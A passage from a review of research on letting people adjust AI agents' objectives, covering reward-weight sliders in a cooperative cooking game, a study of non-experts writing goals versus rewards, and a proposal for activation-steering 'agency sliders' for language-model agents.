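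After training, a person can set a weight to −1 ("Discourage"), 0 ("Neutral") or 1 ("Encourage"). If the weight on delivering is −1, an agent that delivers a dish gains the shared point but loses one, for a net reward of zero. It still gets the full point when its partner delivers, so it has a reason to leave that job to the partner.

McDonald and Gonzalez first tested the agent with the controls hidden and every weight at zero. The 59 participants also played with an agent that had trained only with copies of itself. On four of the five kitchen layouts, teams with the Behavior Shaping agent delivered significantly more dishes, and people preferred it. Since nobody could use the controls, the higher scores came from the agent's training. The researchers attribute both results to the random weights used in training, which gave the agent practice with many kinds of partner. Scores did not improve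 on the fifth layout, where one chef has to do all three jobs and varying the weights produced little useful variety.

The next experiment tested the controls themselves. Another 116 people played with three versions of the agent. They chose the settings of one, could see but not change the settings of another, and could neither see nor change those of the third. After each round, they rated the agent on a 21-step scale. The table shows how many steps each factor added to the ratings, with the score and layout held constant where relevant.

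| Factor | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing fixed settings, compared with hidden ones | 1.76 | 0.39 (not significant) | 0.18 (not significant) |
| Choosing the settings, compared with hidden ones | 2.09 | 1.55 | 1.39 |
| Delivering one more dish | 0.90 | 1.25 | 1.23 |

People found the agent more predictable when they could see its settings, even if they couldn't choose them. They rated it as more effective and enjoyable only when they could choose the settings, and they valued this choice slightly more than an extra dish. They were also more annoyed when the agent ignored settings they had chosen themselves.

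Control therefore improved satisfaction. The analysis holds the score constant, so it doesn't show whether control also improved performance. People's choices give some reason to doubt that it did. On three layouts, they tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, although other settings scored as well or better and every dish earned them a bonus. McDonald and Gonzalez think people were willing to give up some points for a more predictable partner. Another possible explanation is that people didn't know which settings worked best, because they had only three rounds on each layout to try nine combinations.

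### Can non-experts write the reward?

A slider changes the weight of a reward that somebody else wrote. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested whether people without AI expertise could write the whole objective, as either a goal or a reward. A goal was a list of facts that should be true at the end. A reward was a table of points for taking a certain action while a certain fact was true, such as 50 points for ending the task while the robot is holding a suitcase.

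Participants watched a video of a robot moving a suitcase, an arm stacking blocks or a self-driving car picking up a passenger. They then had to write a goal and a reward that would produce the same behaviour. For each reward, a program calculated the best behaviour and checked it against the video.

| Version of the study | People | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 15 | 18% | 47% |
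| Videos that highlight when a fact stops being true | 5 | 73% | 67% |
| Suitcase task only, with points for facts instead of actions | 15 | 67% | 67% |

Goals scored low in the main study because people often listed facts that were true only partway through, such as the robot holding a suitcase that it had put down by the end. Once the videos made such changes obvious, goals and rewards scored about the same.

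People still strongly preferred goals, and 87% of those in the main study found them easier to write. Goals took 82 seconds on average, compared with 149 for rewards, and people rated the workload at 9.4 out of 20 for goals and 12.7 for rewards. Another 15 people predicted a robot's behaviour from a finished objective, choosing the right video 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards.

For simple tasks, these results count against the assumption that ordinary people can't write a reward, which is often why researchers turn to comparisons. But "equally able" partly means equally likely to make mistakes, since a third of the rewards were wrong in the two follow-up versions and just over half in the main study. The samples were also too small to rule out a moderate difference, and Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

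The participants also had help from a video that showed exactly what they wanted and an interface that listed the six or seven facts that could matter. An owner who dislikes how a robot walks has no such list, so comparisons may still suit them better, though the study didn't test this.

Rewards for continuous movement are harder to get right. In *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025), non-experts wrote reward functions for simulated robots and revised them after watching the results. Some of their rewards resembled the engineers' original for a robot-arm task but gave the terms different weights, and a standard learning algorithm did worse with those rewards. ACORD and Behavior Shaping reduce this risk because the policy is trained across a range of settings before a user adjusts them, and the user sees the effect of a change without retraining.

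Rani and colleagues suggest that a better interface might also make rewards less tiring to specify. In *MyoInteract* (2026), 12 workshop participants set up a reinforcement learning task with sliders and consistently found them intuitive. Eight were new to reinforcement learning. This is evidence that sliders feel easy to use, but not that people set them correctly.

### Who chooses the controls

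ACORD and Behavior Shaping require no labels from the user or the builder, but they do require engineering and computing. Sheidlower and colleagues chose the features, defined failure and wrote a formula for progress. Their painting robot needed about three hours of fine-tuning after its training in simulation. McDonald and Gonzalez wrote three rewards and trained each agent for 500 million steps. PECAN doesn't need formulas for its styles, but it needs demonstrations of every combination of extremes, which means four combinations for two properties and 32 for five.

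The user can adjust only the attributes the designers thought of. A slider for naturalness would need something like a learned attribute to measure it. Lee and colleagues' system, FLEX, can add a missing concept from a typed sentence, but it then needs demonstrations to learn the concept's weight. Sheidlower and colleagues acknowledge that they assume designers know what people care about, and suggest working with users to find out. They also warn that many sliders could be hard to use.

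Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose "agency sliders" for agents built on large language models. One would control how rigidly the agent sticks to its preferences, another how far it proceeds without human oversight, and a third how persistently it pursues a goal. Each slider would add a chosen direction to the model's internal activations, $h\leftarrow h+\alpha v$, and adjust the strength $\alpha$ until a separate probe measured the requested level. Boddy and Joseph have not built these sliders and report no experiments. Their design builds on a working dashboard by Chen and colleagues (2024) that let users change a chatbot's internal representation of their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. That dashboard doesn't show that the same technique can control how persistently an agent pursues a goal. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026)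 reports tests of a different method, changing the weights of named criteria in a language model's reward. This shifted the model's political lean and its balance between helpfulness and harmfulness largely independently, but neither is a measure of agency. Boddy and Joseph also want regulators to set maximum levels of agency, so users might not be free to move the sliders all the way.
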